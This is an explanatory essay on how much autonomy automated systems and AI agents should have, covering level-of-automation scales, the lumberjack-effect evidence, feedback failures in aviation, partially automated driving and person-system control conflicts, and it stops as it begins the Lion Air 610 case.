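# When a system's level of autonomy is wrong: errors, control conflicts and disuse

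## Levels of autonomy and what makes one wrong

An autopilot holds a course while the pilot talks to air traffic control, and a coding agent edits files while a programmer reads the changes. In each case someone has decided how much of the work the system does by itself and how much it leaves to the person. This division is the system's level of autonomy, which older texts call its "level of automation". When the level does not suit the task, the person or the moment, people miss errors they could have caught. Person and system may also start undoing each other's work, and some users become annoyed enough to switch the system off.

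Suppose a mail assistant can sort incoming messages, draft replies and send them, and that it handles 100 messages a day and gets two wrong. The software and its error rate stay the same however much its owner lets it do. If it only sorts, two messages a day end up in the wrong folder. If it drafts replies, two drafts are bad, and the owner will probably notice them because someone still has to press "send". If it sends the replies itself, two people outside the company receive a wrong price or a promise that nobody meant to make, and the owner may first hear of it from their answers.

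Less autonomy is not always safer. Suppose the owner tells the same assistant to ask before it files anything. It now asks 100 questions a day, and the right answer to 98 of them is yes. Many owners would soon stop reading the questions or stop using the assistant.

How much harm a system's autonomy can do depends on the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million individual actions by agents running on the AI company's models, each scored by its model Claude from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents that watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the total. The same mail assistant could both alert staff and email customers. The scores are rough, and the paper uses them only to compare actions with each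 other.

### The ten-level scale

In the 1970s people commonly spoke of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, offered ten levels in place of the two. Their subject was the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, where a human operator and a computer can divide the work in many ways. The version that Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints comes from a paper of 2000. In plain words it runs as follows:

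1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only on request.
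9. The computer acts and tells the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The levels are ordered but unevenly spaced. Moving the mail assistant from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options it offers, but moving it from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the owner doesn't respond. If the owner is in a meeting all afternoon, a level 5 reply waits in the outbox, while a level 6 reply goes out when the time for a veto has passed. At levels 7 to 9, the computer always acts alone, and the only change is in how much the person is told. The scale therefore combines who acts with how much the person knows.

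Other scales have fewer levels, and the number a scale needs depends on who uses it. Gawron describes a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which the system does nothing, suggests, acts with the person's agreement, acts unless the person vetoes, or acts alone. She adds that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels in practice: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours.

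Critics complained that the ten levels did not help anyone design a system. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan agrees but explains that the 1978 report was meant to counter the all-or-nothing view, not to guide design. The scale is useful for describing what a system does, but designers need other guidance to decide what it should do.

### Four stages of the work

The scale as printed in 2000 covers choosing an action and taking it. It leaves out the earlier work of gathering and analysing information, nearly all of which a system can do while leaving the choice to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the mail assistant, these are fetching new messages and looking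 up the sender; working out that a message is an urgent complaint; choosing, say, a refund over an apology; and sending the letter. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages in the same system.

The table shows one way to set up the assistant. "High" means the assistant does the work alone, "medium" means it does the work but the owner checks or approves it, "low" means it only offers options, and "none" means the owner does everything.

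| Function | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing newsletters | High: reads all new mail | High: recognises newsletters | High: picks the folder | High: moves the message |
| Answering meeting requests | High: reads the request and the calendar | High: finds the free times | Medium: proposes one time | Medium: sends the reply once the owner approves |
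| Answering complaints | High: collects earlier letters and orders | Medium: writes a summary for the owner to check | Low: offers several possible answers | None: the owner writes and sends the letter |
| Forwarding invoices to accounts | None: the owner finds the invoice | None: the owner checks the amount | None: the owner decides to pay | High: fills in the form and sends it |

A single level of autonomy describes this assistant poorly. Of the sixteen cells, eight are high, four are none and only three are medium, although "medium" would be a fair average. A manager who approved the assistant as a "medium autonomy" product would not know from that label whether it can write to customers unsupervised.

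The tasks in these rows also go wrong in different ways. With invoices, the likely fault is a wrong figure on a form that has already been sent. With complaints, the assistant sends nothing, so the owner appears to be in full control, but if the summary leaves out the customer's second letter, the owner will write a bad answer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents written largely at ExxonMobil, notes that software that only advises can indirectly make human decisions worse. So "none" under the last stage is weak evidence of safety if the cells to its left read "high".

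Researchers also combine level and stage into a single ranking, the degree of automation, which increases with a higher level or a later stage. They use it to predict how people cope when automation fails. The ranking is a reasonable way to compare two versions of one function, but it does not justify giving a whole product a single number.

Some systems already follow the logic of the table. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (October 2026) describes a prototype for directing mine operations.

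The software has three settings. In the suggestion setting, the dispatcher decides. In the approval setting, the software acts after the dispatcher confirms. In the automatic setting, it acts within a list of reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand. The operating company can choose a setting for each class of situation and each software agent separately. Irreversible or safety-critical actions go to a human dispatcher.

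Parasuraman and colleagues also give a reason for care at every stage. Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and it can create new coordination work. The owner who no longer writes replies now edits them, which is a different job with different possible mistakes.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the user, whereas the older scales start from the machine. An AI agent here is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code, in some environment. The paper's five levels correspond to five roles the user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

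They illustrate the roles with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on stay the same in each role. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, gives the agent the reading, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

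From the third role on, the agent does most of the work. A user in the consultant role comments on the agent's plan, answers its questions about which literature matters, and can pause it, but may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something, such as a password or a signature on a consequential step. Feng and colleagues distinguish these two roles by what the agent asks before writing the final report. An agent with a consultant might ask what the report should contain, whereas an agent with an approver has already picked a format and asks only for approval. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

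The same roles apply to the mail assistant. An operator asks it for a draft, and a collaborator splits the inbox with it. A consultant tells it which clients need a gentle tone. An approver approves a finished letter before the assistant sends it, while an observer sees the letter only after it has been sent.

Other frameworks have begun to adopt the scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to grade agents inside companies and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. A label may describe the role of the AI or of the person, depending on the framework. Morris and colleagues name the AI's role in their levels of artificial general intelligence, so their "consultant" is a system that a person consults, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the system consults.

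### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. This makes autonomy a decision by developers rather than a result of the model's capability. An agent that scores well on every test has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weaker agent can have a lot if its task is simple and narrow.

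They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. In practice, agency depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The person in charge can therefore control the two separately. The owner of the mail assistant can limit its autonomy by making it ask before sending, or limit its agency by withholding access to the outgoing mail server.

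Some usage data suggest that a system's autonomy depends on more than its capability. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest ones, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas a jump with each new model would be expected if capability alone set the level of autonomy. This suggests that users were giving the same models more autonomy. Anthropic notes that the measure is imperfect, because a faster model finishes sooner and a harder task takes longer. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

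Zheng and colleagues accept the separation but object that it doesn't explain how to choose a level, since the five roles come without a procedure for assessing what an agent can do or how much harm its mistakes would do. They propose two scales of five levels each, one for capability and one for what the organisation permits. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. The permitted level can't exceed the agent's capability but may be set anywhere below it, depending on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the action, and who will answer for it. They expect most real applications to stay in the lowest three permitted levels, where a person starts each task, makes the decisions or supervises the actions.

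The ceiling seems right as a warning but too strict as a rule. An ordinary spam filter is a pattern recogniser, and Zheng and colleagues' table allows such software only the lowest level, where it acts when a person calls on it. Spam filters act on every message unasked, and most people want them to. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope, and Feng and colleagues hold the same view. Capability does limit autonomy, but the relevant capability is competence at the particular function. A general rating of the system is a poor substitute for the same reason that a single level for the whole mail assistant was.

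### The level on paper and the level in practice

People may behave as if a system had a different level of autonomy from the one chosen in its settings. For example, an owner might tell a mail assistant to ask before sending, then press "approve" on every letter without opening it. This person is nominally an approver but in effect an observer, which is a problem because colleagues believe that someone is checking the letters.

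Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. It also reports that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted, and that they caught fewer as prompts piled up. The approval rate alone would prove little, since most commands are harmless. The planted commands are better evidence, though the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

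Users can also have more control than a system's nominal level of autonomy suggests. In its earlier study, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with watching and intervening. A person who watches, stops and redirects the agent has much more control than an observer, as Feng and colleagues define the role.

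That reading is plausible, but other explanations remain. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may come from people finding the setting they wanted all along. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The programmers' habit may not suit other work, because programmers can test an agent's output by running it. The owner of a mail assistant who copied them might interrupt too late, since there is no similar test for a letter to a customer.

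Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. The model contributes by stopping to ask, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Judging a system therefore means checking its settings, whether people read what they approve, and whether they know what they are expected to do, which they often do not. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

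### Three kinds of mismatch

A system's level of autonomy is wrong, or mismatched, when it is too high, too low or changed at the wrong time for the task, the person or the situation. Letting a system send email replies unsupervised may be fine for meeting times but reckless for legal claims, and a setting that suits an owner who checks mail hourly may not suit one who checks it once a week.

A system's level of autonomy is too high when it acts alone on tasks where it is too unreliable, its errors would be too serious, or the person can't check its work well enough. For example, an assistant that settles complaints by itself has too much autonomy if the owner never sees the letters it writes, even if most of them are good.

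The level of autonomy is too low when the system leaves the person work or decisions that it could handle reliably at little risk, and that the person gains nothing by keeping. The 100 questions about filing are an example. But people sometimes do gain from doing a task that a machine could do. Feng and colleagues mention practising a language, where a full machine translation would defeat the purpose.

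The third mismatch concerns timing. A change between two suitable levels can still do harm if the person is unprepared for it or does not know about it. Suppose the assistant sends routine replies while its owner is on holiday, then goes back to only drafting them on Monday. If the owner does not notice, the week's replies pile up unsent while everybody thinks they have been sent. The same fault is far more dangerous in a car, where the driver may have only seconds to react when control is handed over.

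Workload is the effort and attention a task demands, relative to what the person can give. The wrong level of autonomy can make it too high or too low. Gawron, summarising work by Wiener from 1987, reports high workload and fatigue when people do everything by hand, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill when the machine does everything.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An owner who has let the assistant handle a client for a month will have little situation awareness when the assistant hands back the correspondence with a note that the client is threatening to leave.

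Trust is a person's expectation that the system will do its job in circumstances where it might not. How much a person trusts the system matters less than whether that trust matches the system's performance. An owner may be right to trust the assistant with newsletters but wrong to trust it with complaints, and experience with newsletters doesn't show how well it will handle complaints.

When a system's level of autonomy is a poor fit, people misuse or disuse it. The terms come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to fail to monitor it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Both are common, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an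 example of each. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

Misuse is not a reliable sign that a system's level of autonomy is too high, nor disuse that it is too low. If an assistant sends letters its owner would never have sent, the owner may switch it off within the week and stop using it even for newsletters, which is disuse caused by too much autonomy. An owner who gets 100 questions a day and approves them all unread is misusing the assistant by relying on it far more than its error rate warrants, even though somebody chose that setting because it looked cautious.

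## Errors when a system does too much or too little

In normal conditions, a highly autonomous system often performs better than a person would. Errors occur when it meets a situation it can't handle, because by then the person who should step in may no longer be able to. A system with too little autonomy causes errors more directly, by leaving people more work than they can do well.

### How high autonomy leads to errors

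*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, examines the process industries, where an operator in a control room watches over a plant that runs mostly by itself. The operator still has to check that the automatic equipment is working and take over when it isn't, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

First, people take in less information. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

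An operator who checks the plant less often soon loses track of what it is doing. Operators who control a process by hand remember its latest readings and also what they predicted and decided earlier, for example that a tank is filling faster than usual and will need attention before lunch. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic equipment doesn't have that time.

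An automatic controller can also delay the discovery of a fault, because it counteracts the fault and the readings look normal until it reaches its limit. If the controller makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more information, the operator cannot check them one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over then calls for skills that the operator has stopped practising. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction, and has to make further corrections while working that out. The task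 also demands more skill than usual because the plant is behaving abnormally.

Bainbridge noted that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience their successors would never have. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice. To keep in practice, operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, use a simulator. Practice is little help if a failure unfolds within a few seconds, so she argued that the response must then be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

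Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and earlier research, without running an experiment. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of that argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules in place of a human specialist, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, better vigilance would not fully solve the problem, because someone can watch a screen attentively and still understand events less well than a person who has to make the decisions.

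The same worry applies to software that advises people. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI decision aids often automate decisions they were meant only to support. The decision-maker may then become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. They have not measured this effect.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

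If this account is right, more automation should improve routine work and worsen recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), whose title abbreviates "degree of automation", illustrates it with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons using a highly automated version should be faster and more accurate than those using a less automated one while the software works, but do worse when it fails.

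The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by members of the same group. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

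Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment compares three versions of a system, which makes three possible pairs. A pair counts as agreeing if the more automated version gave the higher result, and as disagreeing if it gave the lower one. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if all three pairs agree, −1 if all three disagree, and (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, if two agree and one disagrees. The group treated two versions as tied when the experiment found no statistically significant difference between them, and ties require a slightly different formula. If the two more automated versions tie but both beat the least automated one, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

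The table shows the average tau for each outcome. The last column gives the probability of an average at least that strong, in the expected direction, if automation made no difference.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Probability (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | .291 | .042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
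| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |

More automation clearly helps routine performance, which got worse in only one of the 16 experiments. The losses are less certain because the group tested only for the direction they expected. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold.

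Situation awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments, showed no relation to automation in four and rose in two. The group measured awareness by questioning participants directly, but also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the system, as signs of poor awareness, so it is hard to use the same figures to show that poor awareness leads to mistakes.

Six of the experiments compared automation that gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. For the mail assistant, this is the difference between summarising a complaint and proposing a refund. Across these six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, a much sharper trade-off than in the full set. The group attributes this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose the actions, much as they remember better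 what they have worked out for themselves. This is plausible, but at most three of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, so one more study could easily change the −.90.

The group concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. They also doubted the common advice that medium automation is best. In their data, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, and they could not identify a safe range.

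Ranks don't show how large a difference is. A delay of half a second and a delay of a minute count equally if both are statistically significant, and a difference that an experiment was too small to detect counts as zero. A designer can't use a tau of −.337 to work out how much slower or less accurate a person's recovery will be.

### Nuclear crews who showed no trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that these four lend little support to the trade-off. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better routine work with more automation, but that experiment supplied no figure for their recovery. More automation had no significant effect on any outcome for air traffic controllers. Of the two experiments with military personnel, one found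 worse routine performance with more automation and the other found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in which eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew used four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing automation. In each scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed, and the crew had to deal with it.

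According to the lumberjack effect, the crews should have coped worst with the most automated version. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such difference in performance or workload, and situation awareness rose with automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on their simulator research, gives the awareness result as F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05, with a partial eta squared of .30. This effect size is the share of the variation that goes with the degree of automation after other known sources are removed. The .30 comes from a test for a steady trend across the four versions. The overall comparison implies only about .11, so the rise in awareness is less impressive than it first looks.

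An experiment in a French simulator gave a partly similar result. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014), but handling of failures, situation awareness and workload did not change. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test. Their most basic objection was that the valve had failed rather than the procedure system, and a more automated aid that works may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The awareness questionnaire was about which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's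 position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

They also pointed out that, in the study's own data, operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased (F(3,63) = 5.12, effect size .20), as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. They defend their methods by noting that similar experiments in the same laboratory had detected the expected effects, and that the questionnaire had picked up differences between scenarios elsewhere.

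In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue that the usual definition of failure is too narrow. They seem to be right, since operators often have to manage working software in a broken plant, or software that acts on false sensor readings, as on the Boeing 737 MAX. The other objections are harder to answer. The crews also had good reason to expect another fault after the first scenario, and the lumberjack effect depends partly on surprise.

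The nuclear study therefore doesn't refute the trade-off, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish that it holds for experts. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex work. The evidence is reasonably good for simple tasks that people have only just learned. In a control room or cockpit, the trade-off is a risk to check for, but nobody can predict its size from the laboratory figures.

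### The case against level scales

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude more broadly that scales of autonomy are a poor guide to design. To predict how people will perform at each level, designers would need large amounts of data on human performance under the new system's conditions. A critic observed in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would, and Jamieson and Skraaning think he has turned out to be right.

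They also doubt that anyone can reliably say what level of autonomy a complex system has. Their slides describe an attempt to classify six realistic nuclear scenarios by counting the automatic devices at work and timing how long each was active. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

Practitioners have also had trouble using levels of automation. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed sequence of levels and then abandoned those policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in different combinations, which don't fall into a single order from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the level scales useful, and nobody said yes.

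Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the scales also distract designers from questions that can't be answered by moving a system up or down a scale. One is whether the crew of a highly automated nuclear plant should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all. Another is whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle that exchange.

Much of this is an argument against giving a whole system one number, which already failed for the mail assistant. It is a weaker argument against comparing two versions of a single function, where it is usually obvious which version leaves more to the person. A show of hands at a workshop is also weak evidence.

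### Is poor feedback to blame?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) agreed that people lose touch with automated systems, but blamed a lack of feedback rather than the amount of automation.

One of his cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control. It was badly damaged. The autopilot had been visibly turning the crew's own control wheel all along, but nothing drew their attention to the movement.

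In another case, an aircraft was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot again compensated for the imbalance. This time the second officer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it, although he did not know what it meant. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel had tilted to the right. If the officer had not mentioned the reading, the crew might have found the leak too late.

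Norman imagines a captain handing the flying to an autopilot in one case and to a first officer who flies by hand in another. The captain delegates the same task both times, but a first officer who had to keep correcting to the left would probably say so and wonder aloud why. Norman wanted automation to provide that kind of running commentary. He thought existing systems were intelligent enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed, and that they should become either less intelligent or more so.

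He supports the argument with a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground on its approach to Cape Cod, and the first officer had not realised that the captain was incapacitated. The captain rarely answered callouts anyway, so his silence did not seem unusual. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains secretly pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

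These cases show that poor feedback can cause accidents at any level of autonomy, but not that good feedback makes a high level safe. Feedback might have warned the 747's crew earlier, but it can't restore flying skills that pilots have lost through lack of practice, and that loss is half of Bainbridge's argument. Good feedback is also hard to design. Norman admits that nobody knew how to do it well, and that adding lots of alarms was a bad way to try.

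His view still has supporters in aviation. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including in cases where the automation works as designed but an unsafe event still follows. Feedback and autonomy are probably best treated as separate causes of error, because a designer who can't reduce a system's autonomy can still improve what it shows, though how much this helps is a separate question.

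### Errors from too little autonomy and badly shared work

Reducing a system's autonomy can also cause errors. Someone who does everything by hand stays engaged with the task but may be overloaded, and then makes mistakes through haste and divided attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with a simulated combat aircraft in which tracking errors were highest when pilots did all the work themselves. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Partial automation was therefore the best arrangement for monitoring, although the experiment tested only one way of sharing one job.

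Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, studied a more complex control task and found a stronger case for automating. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, both in normal running and during disruptions. At the highest level, performance also varied least from person to person. A medium level brought much of the benefit and might cost less to build. These results don't conflict with the lumberjack effect, because a disruption to the work is a milder test than a failure of the automation.

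A person and a computer can perform worse when they share a task than when either does it alone. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different divisions of these functions between person and computer, and the automation sometimes failed. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

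One likely reason is that joint work adds steps. The person has to read the computer's options, think of others and compare them all before acting. Bainbridge reports a similar result from a 1980 study in which computer help made performance worse. Operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. The mail assistant that offers four possible answers to a complaint could have the same effect, because an owner who already knows what to write has to read the drafts first.

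Endsley and Kaber also found that people gained most when the computer carried out the chosen action, as long as it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well, in line with the lumberjack effect. But automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, with only a slight gain in performance. This seems to conflict with the idea that awareness drops once a system starts to choose. Perhaps people who no longer had to choose used the spare attention to watch the displays. In a job with other tasks waiting, they might well have turned to those tasks instead.

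### Partly automated driving

Many new cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this partial automation, or level 2 on the car industry's scale from 0 to 5. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman repeated his warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because it works for so many hours that the people supervising it become complacent.

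Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared partial automation with manual driving. They expressed the differences between the two as a number of standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Unlike the ranks in the 2014 meta-analysis, these figures indicate how large the differences are.

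Partial automation most clearly changed where drivers looked. They looked away from the road and other areas relevant to driving more than in manual driving, a medium difference of 0.513. The pattern held when Vasta and Biondi separated glances at the instrument panel from glances elsewhere. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on this outcome.

Overall mental workload hardly differed between manual and partially automated driving (0.039, not significant). Drivers seem to have exchanged the work of driving for the work of supervising the car. When they had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as more demanding, by 0.578. Without a second task, their ratings did not differ significantly. Partial automation may therefore mainly relieve drivers who are also doing something else, even though they should not rely on it at those times.

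It is less clear whether drivers do more side activities, such as using a phone. These increased by 0.281 on average, but most of this came from three simulator samples. In those samples the increase was 0.756, whereas on real roads it was 0.109 and not statistically significant. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. On the other hand, an experimenter sat in the car in nearly all the studies, so drivers may have done fewer side activities than they would have alone.

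Looking away matters because a driver may have only a second or two to work out what is wrong, whereas the control room operators Bainbridge described may have several minutes. In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system on drove into the side of a truck crossing the road. The car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

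Whether a driver's hands are on the wheel is only a rough measure of attention, since a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel or hold the wheel while reading a message. The crash still shows how the steps in Bainbridge's account can combine on an ordinary road. Autopilot had handled the trip well enough to give the driver little reason to intervene, and when the truck crossed, neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. A single crash can't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall.

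## Control conflicts between person and system

In the Florida crash, neither the driver nor the car braked. In a control conflict, by contrast, person and system both act, and each undoes or resists what the other has just done. In an ordinary override, one party cancels the other's action and the other does not try to restore it. A driver who touches the brake while cruise control is on takes over the speed, and cruise control stays off. If the car sped up again each time the driver's foot left the pedal, driver and car would be in conflict.

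Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, study such conflicts in homes that control their own lights, blinds and air conditioning. They count a conflict whenever the automation contradicts something a person has recently done or requested. A conflict has high intensity if the system does the exact opposite of the command, as when someone turns on the garden lights and the house turns them off to save energy. It has low intensity if the system leaves a setting outside the range the person wanted, as when someone turns off the lights to nap and the house raises the blinds. To check the distinction, they asked 11 people to rate the strength of 13 kinds of conflict, and the ratings separated into a strong group and a weak one.

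The intensity of a conflict is how directly the two actions clash, and it is a poor guide to harm. A system that turns off garden lights someone wants on is directly opposing that person, but the result is only a nuisance. A car that holds a line half a metre from where the driver wants it is a milder conflict, yet it may hit a cyclist.

### How the loop works

A single clash is usually easy to put right. Most of the damage comes from repeated clashes, which can occur whenever a system keeps checking whether its own target is met. For example, a mail assistant with a rule that invoices belong in the accounts folder may keep moving an invoice that its owner wants to leave in the inbox as a reminder to query it.

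1. The assistant has no information about the reminder, so it misjudges what the owner wants.
2. It files the invoice.
3. The owner drags the invoice back to the inbox.
4. At its next check the assistant finds an invoice outside the accounts folder, which its rule defines as an error.
5. It files the invoice again.

The owner's correction contains the one fact the assistant lacks, but the assistant treats it as a fault to repair. The loop continues until the owner gives up, changes the rule or switches the assistant off. A loop can also start when the person's goal is ordinary but the system misjudges the situation, as happened on a flight in Indonesia.

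### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. For about six minutes before the crash, the pilots and the flight software had been moving the same part of the tail in opposite directions.

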